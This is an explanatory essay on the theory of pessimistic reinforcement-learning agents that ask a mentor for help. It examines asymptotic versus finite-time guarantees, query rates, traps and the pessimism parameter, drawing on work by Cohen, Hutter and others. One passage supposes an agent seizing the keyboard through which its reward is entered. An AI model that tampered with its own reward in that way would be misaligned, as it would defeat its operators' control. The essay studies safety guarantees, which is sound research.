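# Pessimistic and mentor-querying agents: guarantees in the limit and usefulness in finite time

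## How does an agent that asks a mentor for help become useful?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, takes a series of actions and receives a number, the reward, after each. The agent doesn't know at first how its environment works, and most methods let it learn by trial and error. That is fine in a board game but can be dangerous in a hospital or on a road. A smaller line of theoretical work studies agents that assume the worst about what they don't yet understand and can let a mentor choose the action instead. The mentor is a trusted person or a policy that people already know to be safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the examples of a human doctor who supervises AI doctors and a driver who can take over a robotic vehicle.

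The hope is that the agent asks for help often at first, then rarely once it has learned enough to do at least as well as the mentor on its own. Theorists have proved several versions of this, but the most general ones concern what happens as time goes to infinity. An operator who runs an agent for a week or a year needs to know how often it will still ask for help, and how well it will perform, by the end of that time.

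### The act-or-query loop

At each time step, the agent either acts according to its own policy or queries the mentor, who then picks the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history, and a history is every action, observation and reward so far. In both cases, the environment returns a new observation and reward, which are added to the history along with the action.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two sets of beliefs. It updates its beliefs about world-models at every step, whether or not it queries the mentor, but updates its beliefs about models of the mentor only when it queries. The agent that Plaut and colleagues describe has less information because it never observes its payoffs, so everything it learns about good actions comes from queries.

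Designs also differ in how long the mentor keeps control. BoMAI, the agent introduced in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), hands control to a human mentor for a whole episode at a time. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the agent hands over single steps when it loses confidence and longer stretches for exploration. The mentor in this design only needs to know a safe action in each situation, while an overseer who vetoes bad actions has the much harder job of recognising every dangerous one.

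### Why a pessimist gets stuck

Suppose an agent knows that one action always gives a reward of 0.6, and it has never tried a second action. It assigns 90% probability to the hypothesis that the second action gives 0.9, and 10% to the hypothesis that it gives 0. The second action's expected reward is 0.81, so an ordinary reward-maximiser switches to it. A pessimist that takes both hypotheses seriously compares 0.6 with the worst case of 0 and keeps taking the first action.

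The agent also never stops repeating the first action, because doing so gives it no evidence about the second. The weights are still 90 and 10 after a million steps. Ebtekar and Cohen produce the same caution in a different way. Their agent believes that a large loss is possible, although true rewards never fall below zero, and that anything sufficiently new might cause it.

The usual remedy for getting stuck is optimism, which means treating the unknown as promising until experience shows otherwise. Plaut (2025) objects in *Learning When Not to Learn* that optimism assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes, and some mistakes allow no later gains. A mentor can get the agent unstuck without this assumption. If the mentor picks the second action on a single queried step and the reward is 0.9, that observation rules out the bad hypothesis and raises the action's worst case to 0.9, so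 the pessimist switches to it on its own. This helps only with actions that the mentor takes, since the others stay untested.

The agent can eventually outperform its mentor. In a toy example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes finding a suitable rule for when to ask as "a surprisingly intricate task", because the probability of asking has to decay to zero while the agent still learns to earn as much as the mentor. An agent that asks too seldom stays at 0.6, and one that asks at a fixed rate never becomes self-sufficient. BoMAI is more likely to hand an episode to the mentor the more information it expects to gain from doing so.

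### Value, regret and the rest

Value is the reward that a policy can expect from the present moment on, with later rewards counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1, then

$$V_t = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right].$$

The factor in front keeps value between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range. The discount factor sets how far ahead the agent looks, roughly

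$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \text{steps}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ that comes to 100 steps, and a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Regret is the agent's total shortfall against a benchmark, here the mentor. Write $V^m_t$ for the value of letting the mentor take over for good at step $t$, from wherever the agent then stands. Up to time $T$ the regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(V^m_t - V_t\right).$$

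Theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than $T$, so that the shortfall per step goes to zero.

Because the comparison starts from wherever the agent then stands, an agent can count as asymptotically optimal even after destroying itself. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that does this on the first step and earns nothing afterwards. No policy could earn anything from that state, so every later gap is zero. The first gap is at most 1, so the agent's regret under the formula above is also at most 1.

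Plaut and colleagues avoid this by treating each payoff as the chance of surviving that step and multiplying the payoffs together. An agent that survives each step with probability 0.999 falls short of a perfectly safe mentor by only 0.001 per step, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 37%. They therefore ask for subconstant regret, meaning that the total gap in survival probability goes to zero, not just the average gap per step.

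The query probability is the chance that the agent queries on one particular step, given its history $h_{<t}$. With $q_t = 1$ for a query and $q_t = 0$ otherwise,

$$\theta_t = P(q_t = 1 \mid h_{<t}).$$

The query rate is the share of steps so far that were queries:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t.$$

That leaves the transient phase, the early period in which the agent queries often or does worse than its mentor. It has no sharp edge, so any definition needs a tolerance $\varepsilon$, say 1%. The phase then ends at

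$$\tau_\varepsilon = \text{the last } t \text{ at which } \theta_t > \varepsilon \ \text{ or } \ V^m_t - V_t > \varepsilon.$$

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, their agent's value is eventually no more than $\varepsilon$ below the mentor's, for any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, and its query probability goes to zero. So $\tau_\varepsilon$ in the last formula is finite for every $\varepsilon$, but their theorem gives no upper bound on it.

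### What "goes to zero" leaves open

Here are four query probabilities that all go to zero. The expected number of queries is just the sum of the probabilities.

| Query probability at step $t$ | Expected queries in a million steps | Query probability at step one million | Falls to 1% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t^2$ | under 2 | one in a trillion | step 10 |
| $1/t$ | about 14 | one in a million | step 100 |
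| $t^{-1/3}$ | about 15,000 | 1% | step one million |
| $1/\ln t$ | about 79,000 | 7% | about step $10^{43}$ |

At a million steps per second, the agent in the bottom row would take around $10^{30}$ years to reach a query probability of 1%. A proof only that this probability goes to zero would apply equally to all four rows. The third row is close to a real design by Ebtekar and Cohen, which uses $t^{-1/3}$ as the probability of starting a stretch of mentor control. One stretch can last many steps, so the mentor in their design is in control for more steps than the table suggests.

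The rows also differ in whether the questions ever stop. Under $1/t^2$ the expected total over an endless life is about 1.64, so at some point the agent asks its last question. Under $1/t$ it never does. As Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ still explores infinitely often. Between step one million and step one trillion it would ask about 14 more times, and somebody has to be on call for nearly a trillion steps to answer. The operator could send the mentor home once the agent is good enough, as *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) suggests for BoMAI, but that gives up any guarantee of further improvement. Nor can a designer always pick a schedule that stops. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike argues that an agent can approach the best possible policy in general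 environments only if it explores infinitely often, each time for a whole horizon. (Matching a mentor is a lower bar than that.)

A sublinear number of queries is a weaker property than a finite number. The count may grow forever, but it must grow more slowly than time, so the query rate goes to zero. The last three rows all have this property. Plaut and colleagues require a stronger one, a single sublinear bound on the expected count that holds for every payoff function and every mentor policy their model allows. A theorem about the limit alone doesn't require a common bound, so the query rate can fall at a different speed in each environment, and very slowly in some.

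If the query probability tends to zero, the expected number of queries grows sublinearly. But the number can grow sublinearly even when the probability does not tend to zero. For example, an agent that queries only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is certain to query at each of them, asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, but its query probability returns to 1 at every one of those steps.

A single agent can combine these behaviours. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of times their agent defers for safety stays below a fixed bound, however long it runs, while the number of exploratory deferrals keeps growing sublinearly. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a guarantee only in the limit.

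Performance guarantees can be just as loose. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter define a weak form of optimality that concerns only the average over the agent's life. They use an average to allow a vanishing fraction of serious errors. An agent that made serious errors at the pace of the table's third row, 15,000 in the first million steps, would meet this definition.

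### Any finite delay is compatible with the limit

We could change Cohen and Hutter's agent so that it always defers to the mentor for its first $N$ steps, where $N$ can be a thousand or a trillion. After step $N$, it would run as designed, with the beliefs it has by then as its new starting beliefs.

Their theorem still applies to the agent that starts at step $N+1$. The theorem requires a countable set of hypotheses, with positive weight on the true environment and on the true mentor. With probability 1, Bayesian updating never reduces the weight of a true hypothesis to zero, so both weights are still positive after the first $N$ steps. The modified agent therefore matches its mentor in the limit, and its query probability goes to zero. Since this works for every $N$, the asymptotic guarantee allows any finite delay. If the deployment ends before step $N$, the operator gets only the mentor's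 work, despite also paying for the agent.

Cohen and Hutter mention such a prefix favorably. Their safety bound is weak when the agent initially assigns little probability to the truth, and they note that $N$ mentor-led actions at the start could make that probability quite large in practice.

The same thing happens in a neighbouring field. *Logical Induction* (2016) sets a long-run standard for methods that assign probabilities to mathematical statements day by day. One of its theorems is that changing a method's probabilities on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it meets the standard, so a method that meets it would still do so if its probabilities on day 23 were replaced with useless ones.

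The limit theorem gives no reason to think that any particular agent learns quickly, though the agent may still do so. Theorists have a reasonable justification for working with limits, which John Aslanides gives in *AIXIjs* (2017). The time an agent needs to learn depends on its environment, so no single time is fair for judging it in every environment.

A proof that queries grow no faster than some constant times $T^{2/3}$ does not rule out a long delay before the agent becomes useful if the constant is unstated. An agent that follows the query schedule $t^{-1/3}$ satisfies the bound with a constant of 1.5. If a million mentor-led steps are added at the start, the agent still satisfies it with a constant of 101.5. At step one million, that constant allows 1,015,000 queries, which is more than the number of steps, so any agent would satisfy the bound. A constant of 1.5 allows only 15,000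 queries by then, and the delayed agent exceeds that limit. Ruling out a long delay therefore requires a finite-time bound, which is an inequality with its constants given, and those constants must be small enough.

In a deployment of limited length, an agent's usefulness depends first on how many queries it makes, since each takes somebody's time and money, and then on how much reward it loses before it catches up with its mentor, including any it can never recover. Both can become negligible per step if the agent runs for long enough. Other limitations persist however long it runs, and a limit theorem about matching the mentor does not account for them. For example, Ebtekar and Cohen's agent does not distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so some harmless actions remain unavailable to it. It may also never be able to achieve a result that requires more skill than any of its mentors has.

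## Why is the general guarantee only about the limit?

Cohen and Hutter assume very little about their pessimistic agent's world. It may change over time and never return to the same state, and each outcome may depend on the entire history. The theorems require only that the agent's countable lists of world-models and mentor-models include the true ones. This generality is the main attraction of the design, but it makes it very hard to prove how soon the agent will be useful.

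### How the agent decides

The agent starts by giving every world-model a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1. After each step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to what just happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again. These updated weights are the agent's posterior over world-models. The agent keeps a separate posterior over mentor-models.

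To choose an action, the agent ranks the world-models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. At $\beta = 0.95$ the agent is "95% pessimistic". For every policy, the agent then finds the lowest value that any model in this top set gives it, and it picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. If $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ is the top set, the pessimistic value is

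$$Y_t = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

Before it acts, the agent decides whether to query. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and computes $X_t$, the value that this mentor would get in this world. It also draws a positive noise term $Z_t$, for example a number spread evenly between 0 and 2. It queries if

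$$X_t > Y_t + Z_t \quad\text{or}\quad Y_t = 0.$$

So the agent is more likely to query the mentor the more the mentor might gain over the agent's worst case. The second trigger, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition, applies when every policy has some model in the top set under which it never earns any reward again. They assume that true rewards always stay above some small positive number, so that the agent eventually stops taking such models seriously.

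In the earlier example, an agent knows that one action gives a reward of 0.6, and it assigns 90% probability to a second action giving 0.9 and 10% to it giving 0. At $\beta = 0.95$, the top set has to include both hypotheses, because the more likely one has only 90% probability. Sticking with the known action has a worst-case value of 0.6. Trying the second action once, and going back if it gives nothing, has a slightly lower worst-case value of 0.594 when $\gamma = 0.99$, so the agent won't try the second action even once.

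Now suppose the agent is sure that its mentor always takes the second action. With probability 0.9 it draws the good world, where the mentor's value is 0.9, and it queries if the noise is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. The probability of a query is therefore 13.5% per step, and the first query comes after about seven steps on average. If the mentor's action gives a reward of 0.9, the agent keeps taking that action and never queries again.

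At $\beta = 0.85$, the top set contains only the good hypothesis, so the agent takes the second action immediately, without asking the mentor. Its first try gets nothing one time in ten.

No computer could run this agent on a rich problem. The algorithm in the paper looks far enough ahead to estimate values to within a chosen error. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01, it must look 459 steps ahead, and even with two actions, two possible rewards and nothing else to observe, that makes about $10^{276}$ possible futures. In his Oxford thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) still calls the learner "idealized". The theorems are therefore the main evidence about how it would behave.

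### What the theorems promise

Two corollaries in the paper describe performance. Write $\pi^\beta$ for the agent's own pessimistic policy, $\pi^m$ for the mentor's policy and $\mu$ for the true world. Corollary 6 is that, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \left[V_\mu^{\pi^\beta}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi^m}(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0.$$

With probability 1, the agent eventually matches its mentor to within any tolerance. By Corollary 7, the query probability $\theta_t$ also tends to zero with probability 1.

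The second result, Corollary 7, doesn't imply that the agent ever stops querying the mentor, since it would also allow the earlier $1/t$ schedule, under which the questions never stop. Cohen and Hutter's paper does prove that the zero condition holds only finitely often. The other trigger would fire finitely often only if the query probabilities had a finite sum, and the paper doesn't show that they do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, therefore claimed more than the paper proves when he wrote, in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the design, that such an agent queries the mentor "finitely many times". An operator who relied on his summary might plan for the questions to stop when they never do.

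### Why the proof gives no date

Cohen and Hutter prove Corollary 6 by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's value exceeds the agent's by more than 0.07 at infinitely many moments. The true world-model and the true mentor-model always keep some weight, so at each of those moments there is at least a fixed positive probability that the agent draws both, the noise is small, and the agent queries. The agent therefore sees the mentor act at infinitely many of those moments, and its predictions about the mentor's next step become accurate.

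Once the agent's predictions are accurate enough, the mentor's advantage can't come from the next step, because the agent would already have a policy that collects it. The advantage must therefore come from at least two steps ahead. By the same argument, it must come from at least three steps ahead, then four, and so on. But later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, all rewards from 349 steps ahead onwards are worth less than 0.03 in total, which is too little to account for the advantage that must still remain. So the mentor cannot be ahead by 0.07 infinitely often.

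Each round of this argument relies on a time after which the agent's predictions are accurate enough. The lemma behind it shows that such a time exists, but not when it comes, and the proof uses 349 of these times in a row. The contradiction shows that the bad moments eventually end, but it doesn't limit how many there are or how late the last one is.

We could try to extract a date by putting numbers into the proof. With noise spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance that it falls below 0.01 is 0.005. Even if the true models have nearly all the weight, the proof guarantees a query probability of only about 0.005 at each step of the run it needs. For 349 mentor-led steps in a row, the guaranteed probability is about

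$$0.005^{349} \approx 10^{-803}.$$

That is enough for a theorem about infinite time, because anything with a fixed positive probability on each try eventually happens if there are infinitely many tries. It is useless for a deployment of any realistic length. The agent would probably do far better, since the figure multiplies together hundreds of worst cases, but the proof doesn't show how much better.

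Ebtekar and Cohen note that if the hypothesis class is broad enough to include every computable world, confidence that all future rewards will be non-negative can grow more slowly than any computable function.

### Two doors and a trap

Cohen and Hutter write, "Ideally, we would have finite bounds instead of merely asymptotic results." They knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, except bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own behaviour. They add that regret bounds are impossible in such environments because of traps.

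A small example shows why. An agent must open one of two doors on its first step. In the first possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 on every step forever, and the right door to a reward of 0. In the second world, the doors are swapped. Jan Leike uses the same construction in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, where he calls the outcomes heaven and hell.

Suppose the agent opens the left door with probability $p$. Measure its regret against a policy that knew the right answer from the start. After $T$ steps, the expected regret is

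$$(1-p)\,T \ \text{ in the first world}, \qquad p\,T \ \text{ in the second}.$$

The losses in the two worlds add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more. Over a million steps, any agent without help loses at least 500,000 in one of the two worlds. The agent learns which world it is in only by opening a door, and by then it can't use the knowledge. A better learning rule wouldn't help, because nothing the agent observes before its choice distinguishes the two worlds.

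The usual approach is to assume that the problem doesn't arise. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves sublinear regret by adding a recoverability assumption, under which an agent that switches to the best policy at any time can still get back most of the value. The two-door world violates this assumption on the first step. Another approach is to measure regret separately for each episode and treat earlier events as given. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Vanessa Kosoy, points out that an agent can then enter a trap and still have sublinear regret. Kosoy instead allows traps and adds an advisor, and obtains a regret bound under stronger assumptions about the world.

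A mentor who knows which door is good solves the example with one query. Suppose the pessimistic agent gives each world a weight of one half and $\beta$ is at least 0.5. Its top set must then contain both worlds. Each door has a worst case of 0, so the zero condition holds and the agent is certain to query. The mentor opens the good door, the reward of 1 rules out the other world, and the agent needs no more help. At $\beta = 0.4$, the top set contains only one world, so the agent opens a door without asking and ends up in the trap half the time.

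Traps therefore only partly explain why there is no finite-time bound. They rule out a general regret bound for an agent without help, measured against the best policy from the beginning. Corollary 6 uses an easier benchmark, the mentor's value from the agent's current situation, and traps don't rule out a finite bound against that benchmark. Ebtekar and Cohen later proved such a bound for a different agent in similarly general worlds. The 2020 agent has no such bound because the proof of its guarantee works only by contradiction, using convergence results that give no rates.

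### What happens to an agent that explores by itself

A designer could also drop the mentor and make the agent explore thoroughly enough to find the best policy unaided. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines the consequences for agents whose value approaches the best attainable from their current position in every computable environment. It assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever.

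They prove that under these conditions, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible, roughly, if the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity with a real chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can't even destroy itself has lost most of its power to act.

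The proof relies on rewards that the agent can never rule out. Suppose the agent has tried a dangerous plan ten times and then stopped. Some computable world matches everything it has seen so far, but in that world the eleventh try brings maximal reward forever. An agent that never makes the eleventh try is far from optimal there. To be asymptotically optimal in every computable world, the agent has to keep trying every plan that remains available. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 0.004%.

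An agent that maximises expected reward can avoid this, because it may decide that exploring isn't worth the risk, but it can then miss a better option. In the paper's example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 after that, and the date may never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the very start has an expected value of 0.5875, which is more than 0.5. After a failed try at step 100, another try has an expected value of at most about 0.455. The agent therefore maximises expected reward by taking the safe action forever, and it misses the higher reward if the second action starts giving 1 at step 200.

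Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Like BoMAI, it is more likely to defer the more it expects to learn, and when it doesn't defer, it maximises expected reward. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn. If the deferral probability kept rising back above some fixed level, the agent would in expectation learn more than that. The deferral probability therefore tends to zero, and Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's.

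Both results are also about the limit. One step of the proof contains explicit constants, but they allow one component of the deferral probability to decline very slowly. For each run length $m$, this step bounds the sum over all time of the $(m+1)$th power of that component. With $m = 10$, the component could shrink like $t^{-0.1}$, so a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times as many steps. The bound also grows as the prior weight of the truth shrinks.

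Mentee did better than this in a small experiment. Cohen and colleagues put it on a ten-by-ten grid that contained reward dispensers, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and traps, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred on 6.7% of steps, with a reported spread of 2.5 percentage points, and its deferral probability fell slowly.

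The conditions were favourable, though. A random walker is easy to beat, and the agent knew in advance that each cell was empty or held a wall, a dispenser or a trap. That hypothesis class is far smaller than the one in the theorems.

Mentee explores safely but isn't safe overall. When it acts by itself, it relies on its average prediction, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a bad generalisation could lead it to destruction. Pessimism is meant to address this risk.

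### The price of a safe β

Theorem 11 is the pessimistic agent's safety guarantee. Take any event $E$ that has never happened and that a computer can recognise within set limits on time and memory. Then

$$P(\text{the agent causes the first occurrence of } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the truth. The constant $c_E$ compares it with the weight of a second model, $\mu_E$, which matches the true world until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever after:

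$$c_E = \frac{w(\mu_E)}{w(\mu)}.$$

The denominator of the bound is therefore the prior weight of $\mu_E$. While $\mu_E$ is in the top set, causing $E$ has a worst case of zero, so the agent either prefers another action or, if every action has a worst case of zero, defers to the mentor. The agent is designed to work without being told what $E$ is, because designers can't list every possible disaster in advance. The protection ends once $E$ has happened, so if the mentor causes $E$ once, the agent may cause it again.

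How close to 1 does $\beta$ have to be? Suppose the denominator is $2^{-50}$, which is about $9 \times 10^{-16}$. For a failure chance of at most 1%, $1-\beta$ has to be about

$$9 \times 10^{-18}.$$

Ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic would round this $\beta$ to exactly 1. The assumed weight of $2^{-50}$ is also generous, because in many theoretical priors each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior weight, and 50 bits is only about six characters of text. Under such a prior, a description of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, would put $1-\beta$ near $10^{-303}$.

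The limit guarantees in Corollaries 6 and 7 hold for any $\beta$ below 1, whether it is 0.5 or $1 - 10^{-303}$, so they give no information about how much longer the more pessimistic agent takes to become useful.

Michael Cohen raised the problem in a February 2020 online post announcing his and Hutter's design. He expected a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it started acting. He also wrote that he wasn't sure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. Shah commented that with $\beta$ that high, the agent may always defer and so be useless.

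We can roughly estimate the delay by applying Theorem 11 to an event nobody can prevent, the arrival of step $N$. It has never happened before, and a computer can easily recognise it. The agent can avoid causing it only if the mentor is in control at that step. So if the guarantee covers this event, the agent must query the mentor at step $N$.

Suppose 20 of the 50 bits describe the world, which leaves 30 for the event. A standard way to encode a whole number, which Ebtekar and Cohen also use, takes about

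$$\log_2 N + 2\log_2 \log_2 N\ \text{bits}.$$

That comes to 30 bits or fewer for every $N$ up to about 2.4 million. At the $\beta$ calculated above, there is therefore at least a 99% probability that the mentor chooses all of the first 2.4 million actions, which takes about four weeks at one action per second. The number of actions depends on how the prior encodes dates, and it grows quickly with the complexity of the events to be covered. Allowing ten more bits for the event, with $\beta$ raised to match, would make it several hundred times larger. The guarantee therefore requires behavior close to that of Shah's agent, which always defers, for a long time, although not forever.

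A designer could remove the models in which reward stops on a particular date, since the theorem also holds for a narrower class of models built around a chosen set of events. But the designer would then have to decide beforehand which kinds of events matter, and the agent may have no protection against the rest.

Much lower values of $\beta$ might still be useful. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit those patterns. They also consider an agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on the number somebody types at a keyboard. If both hypotheses are in the top set, seizing the keyboard has a poor worst case, because it wouldn't satisfy the operators. Cohen's post suggests that keeping both hypotheses in the top set takes a much lower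 $\beta$ than the theorem would require to rule out a human catastrophe.

This seems plausible, but the theorem doesn't support it. At $\beta = 0.99$ and a denominator of $2^{-50}$, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 11 trillion, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Does it help if the mentor goes first?

Cohen and Hutter suggest offsetting the small prior weight in the denominator with the $N$ initial mentor-led steps mentioned earlier. But those steps also count as queries. If the mentor leads for the first 100,000 steps of a million-step deployment, the final query rate is at least 10%, even if the agent never asks again. Cohen and Hutter don't say how large $N$ has to be. If each step doubled the odds of the truth against all its rivals combined, about 20 steps would make up for a starting weight of $2^{-20}$. But some rivals may agree with the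 truth about everything the mentor does, so watching the mentor would never reduce their weight relative to the truth.

The models behind the safety guarantee are rivals of this kind. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ and the true model make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights, $c_E$, stays fixed. The mentor's head start can raise $w(\mu)$ to 1 at most, so the denominator can never exceed $c_E$. In the example with 20 bits for the world and 30 for the event, a perfect head start raises the denominator from $2^{-50}$ to $2^{-30}$. The required $1-\beta$ rises about a millionfold, to $9 \times 10^{-12}$, but $\beta$ must still be extremely close to 1.

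The head start doesn't shorten the four weeks of mentor control either. The model in which reward stops at step two million keeps the same weight relative to the truth until that step. For the guarantee to cover every event of up to 30 bits, the mentor still has to choose the action at that step, whether the earlier steps count as a head start or as ordinary queries.

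## How slowly does an agent learn when it considers almost every hypothesis?

One kind of finite bound does hold in worlds as general as the pessimistic agent's. It limits the total error in an agent's predictions about the results of its own actions. This total stays small even if the agent considers every world that a computer could simulate. But an agent can predict almost perfectly for billions of steps and still earn less than its mentor, or be one step away from a disaster that it considers very unlikely.

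### Why list every computable world?

The theorems about the pessimistic agent assume that the true world is on its list. The most cautious way to satisfy this assumption is to list every world that a computer program could produce, using random numbers where the world involves chance. Each program is a finite string of symbols, so the list is countable. Cohen and Hutter give this list as their main example and consider it large enough to make the assumption harmless.

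The agent also needs a starting weight for each world. Ray Solomonoff proposed giving each world a weight of about $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the length in bits of its shortest program. Simple worlds get most of the weight, but every computable world gets some. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, describes this as a union of Occam's razor with Epicurus' principle of multiple explanations.

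An agent that considers almost every hypothesis may give the true one almost no weight at the start. If the true hypothesis's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, its prior weight is about $10^{-301}$. Also, no computer can calculate the agent's predictions to a chosen accuracy. Hutter calls the universal prior enumerable but not estimable, which means that a program can approach its values from below but can never determine how close it is.

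### A budget for prediction errors

The agent predicts by averaging over its world-models, in proportion to their weights. Write $\xi$ for this average, $\mu$ for the true world and $x_t$ for the observation and reward at step $t$, leaving the agent's actions out of the notation. The true world is one term of the average and no other term is negative, so for every possible history

$$\xi(x_{1:T}) \ \ge\ w(\mu)\,\mu(x_{1:T}).$$

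*On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* identifies this kind of inequality as the central ingredient in Solomonoff's convergence proof. The rest takes two lines. Divide by $\xi(x_{1:T})$ and $w(\mu)$, take logarithms, and split the history into single steps. Averaged over the histories that the true world produces, this gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right] \ \le\ \ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

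Each term on the left measures how far the agent's prediction is from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two agree. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $T$, so it is a budget for the agent's entire life. For a truth of 1,000 bits, the budget is

$$1000 \ln 2 \approx 693\ \text{nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

In a deterministic world, each step on which the agent gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less adds at least 0.69 nats to its log loss, and there can be at most 1,000 such steps, one for each bit. If outcomes are partly random, the expected number of steps on which the agent misjudges some outcome's probability by at least 10 percentage points is at most about 35,000. For errors of at least 1 percentage point, the limit is about 3.5 million steps, which would take about 40 days at one step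 per second.

The budget grows so slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the true world's weight. An agent that considers only ten equally likely worlds has a budget of 2.3 nats. If it instead considers every computable world, and the true one takes 1,000 bits to describe, the true world's weight is divided by about $10^{300}$, but the budget is only multiplied by about 300.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that the infinite sum of errors in Solomonoff's theorem is finite, so the errors must tend to zero. It gives the example of a sequence such as the digits of π, where the universal prior predicts the next digit correctly with high probability after seeing the first few.

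All of this applies only to the outcomes of actions that the agent or its mentor actually takes. The pessimist that takes a known reward of 0.6 forever predicts that reward correctly at every step. It uses none of its budget, and it learns nothing about the action that would have given 0.9.

### The errors can come late

The budget limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Suppose the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0 until step one billion, when the rewards swap. A rival model is identical except that the rewards never swap. If the swap takes 20 extra bits to describe, the true model starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight.

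For the first billion steps, which take about 32 years at one step per second, both models make the same predictions, so their relative weights don't change. The agent predicts nearly perfectly until step one billion, when it gives the actual outcome a probability of about one in a million, an error of about 14 nats. A total error limit of 693 nats allows 50 errors of this size, at any steps that can be described in few enough bits.

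A billion steps without a change are therefore no evidence against a change at the next step. If the change only swaps what two levers do, the agent loses a little reward and corrects itself, but if pulling the left lever now leads into a trap, the agent learns this too late to avoid it.

Moments are more suspicious when they have shorter descriptions. An arbitrary date around step one billion takes about 40 bits under the standard code for whole numbers, but step one billion itself can be described much more briefly as "ten to the ninth". Ebtekar and Cohen make this precise with stopping complexity, which Vovk and Pavlovic introduced in 2017. It is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly the present moment. The program can halt at a date, or when the agent enters a certain room for the first or hundredth time.

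A related quantity is the probability that a randomly chosen program halts at the present moment. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the universal prior always gives at least a fixed multiple of this probability to the hypothesis that every reward from now on is the worst possible. The agent's doubt therefore jumps at moments that a short program can pick out. Over an endless history, these halting probabilities add up to less than 1, so fewer than 100 moments can have a halting probability of 1% or more. But those moments can be arbitrarily far apart, so there is no fixed date by which the agent is sure to have passed them all.

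Errors can also be so small that a long search uses little of the budget. Suppose an agent with no mentor has to find a 20-bit code for a lock and can try one code per step. There are about a million codes, so it needs about half a million tries on average. It expects almost every try to fail and is nearly always right, so the first half million failures use only 0.69 of the 14 nats in its budget. Each extra bit in the code adds 0.69 nats to the budget but doubles the length of the search. A mentor who knows the code would open the lock on the first query.

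### The near future and the whole future

Predicting the next step is easier than predicting a step further ahead. Lemma 2 in Ebtekar and Cohen's paper, which they proved for the analysis of their own agent, shows how much easier. Suppose true rewards are never negative. Let $D_s(t)$ be the probability the agent assigns, after step $t$, to the reward $s$ steps later being negative or missing. Then

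$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_s(0) + D_s(1) + D_s(2) + \dots\big] \ \le\ s\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

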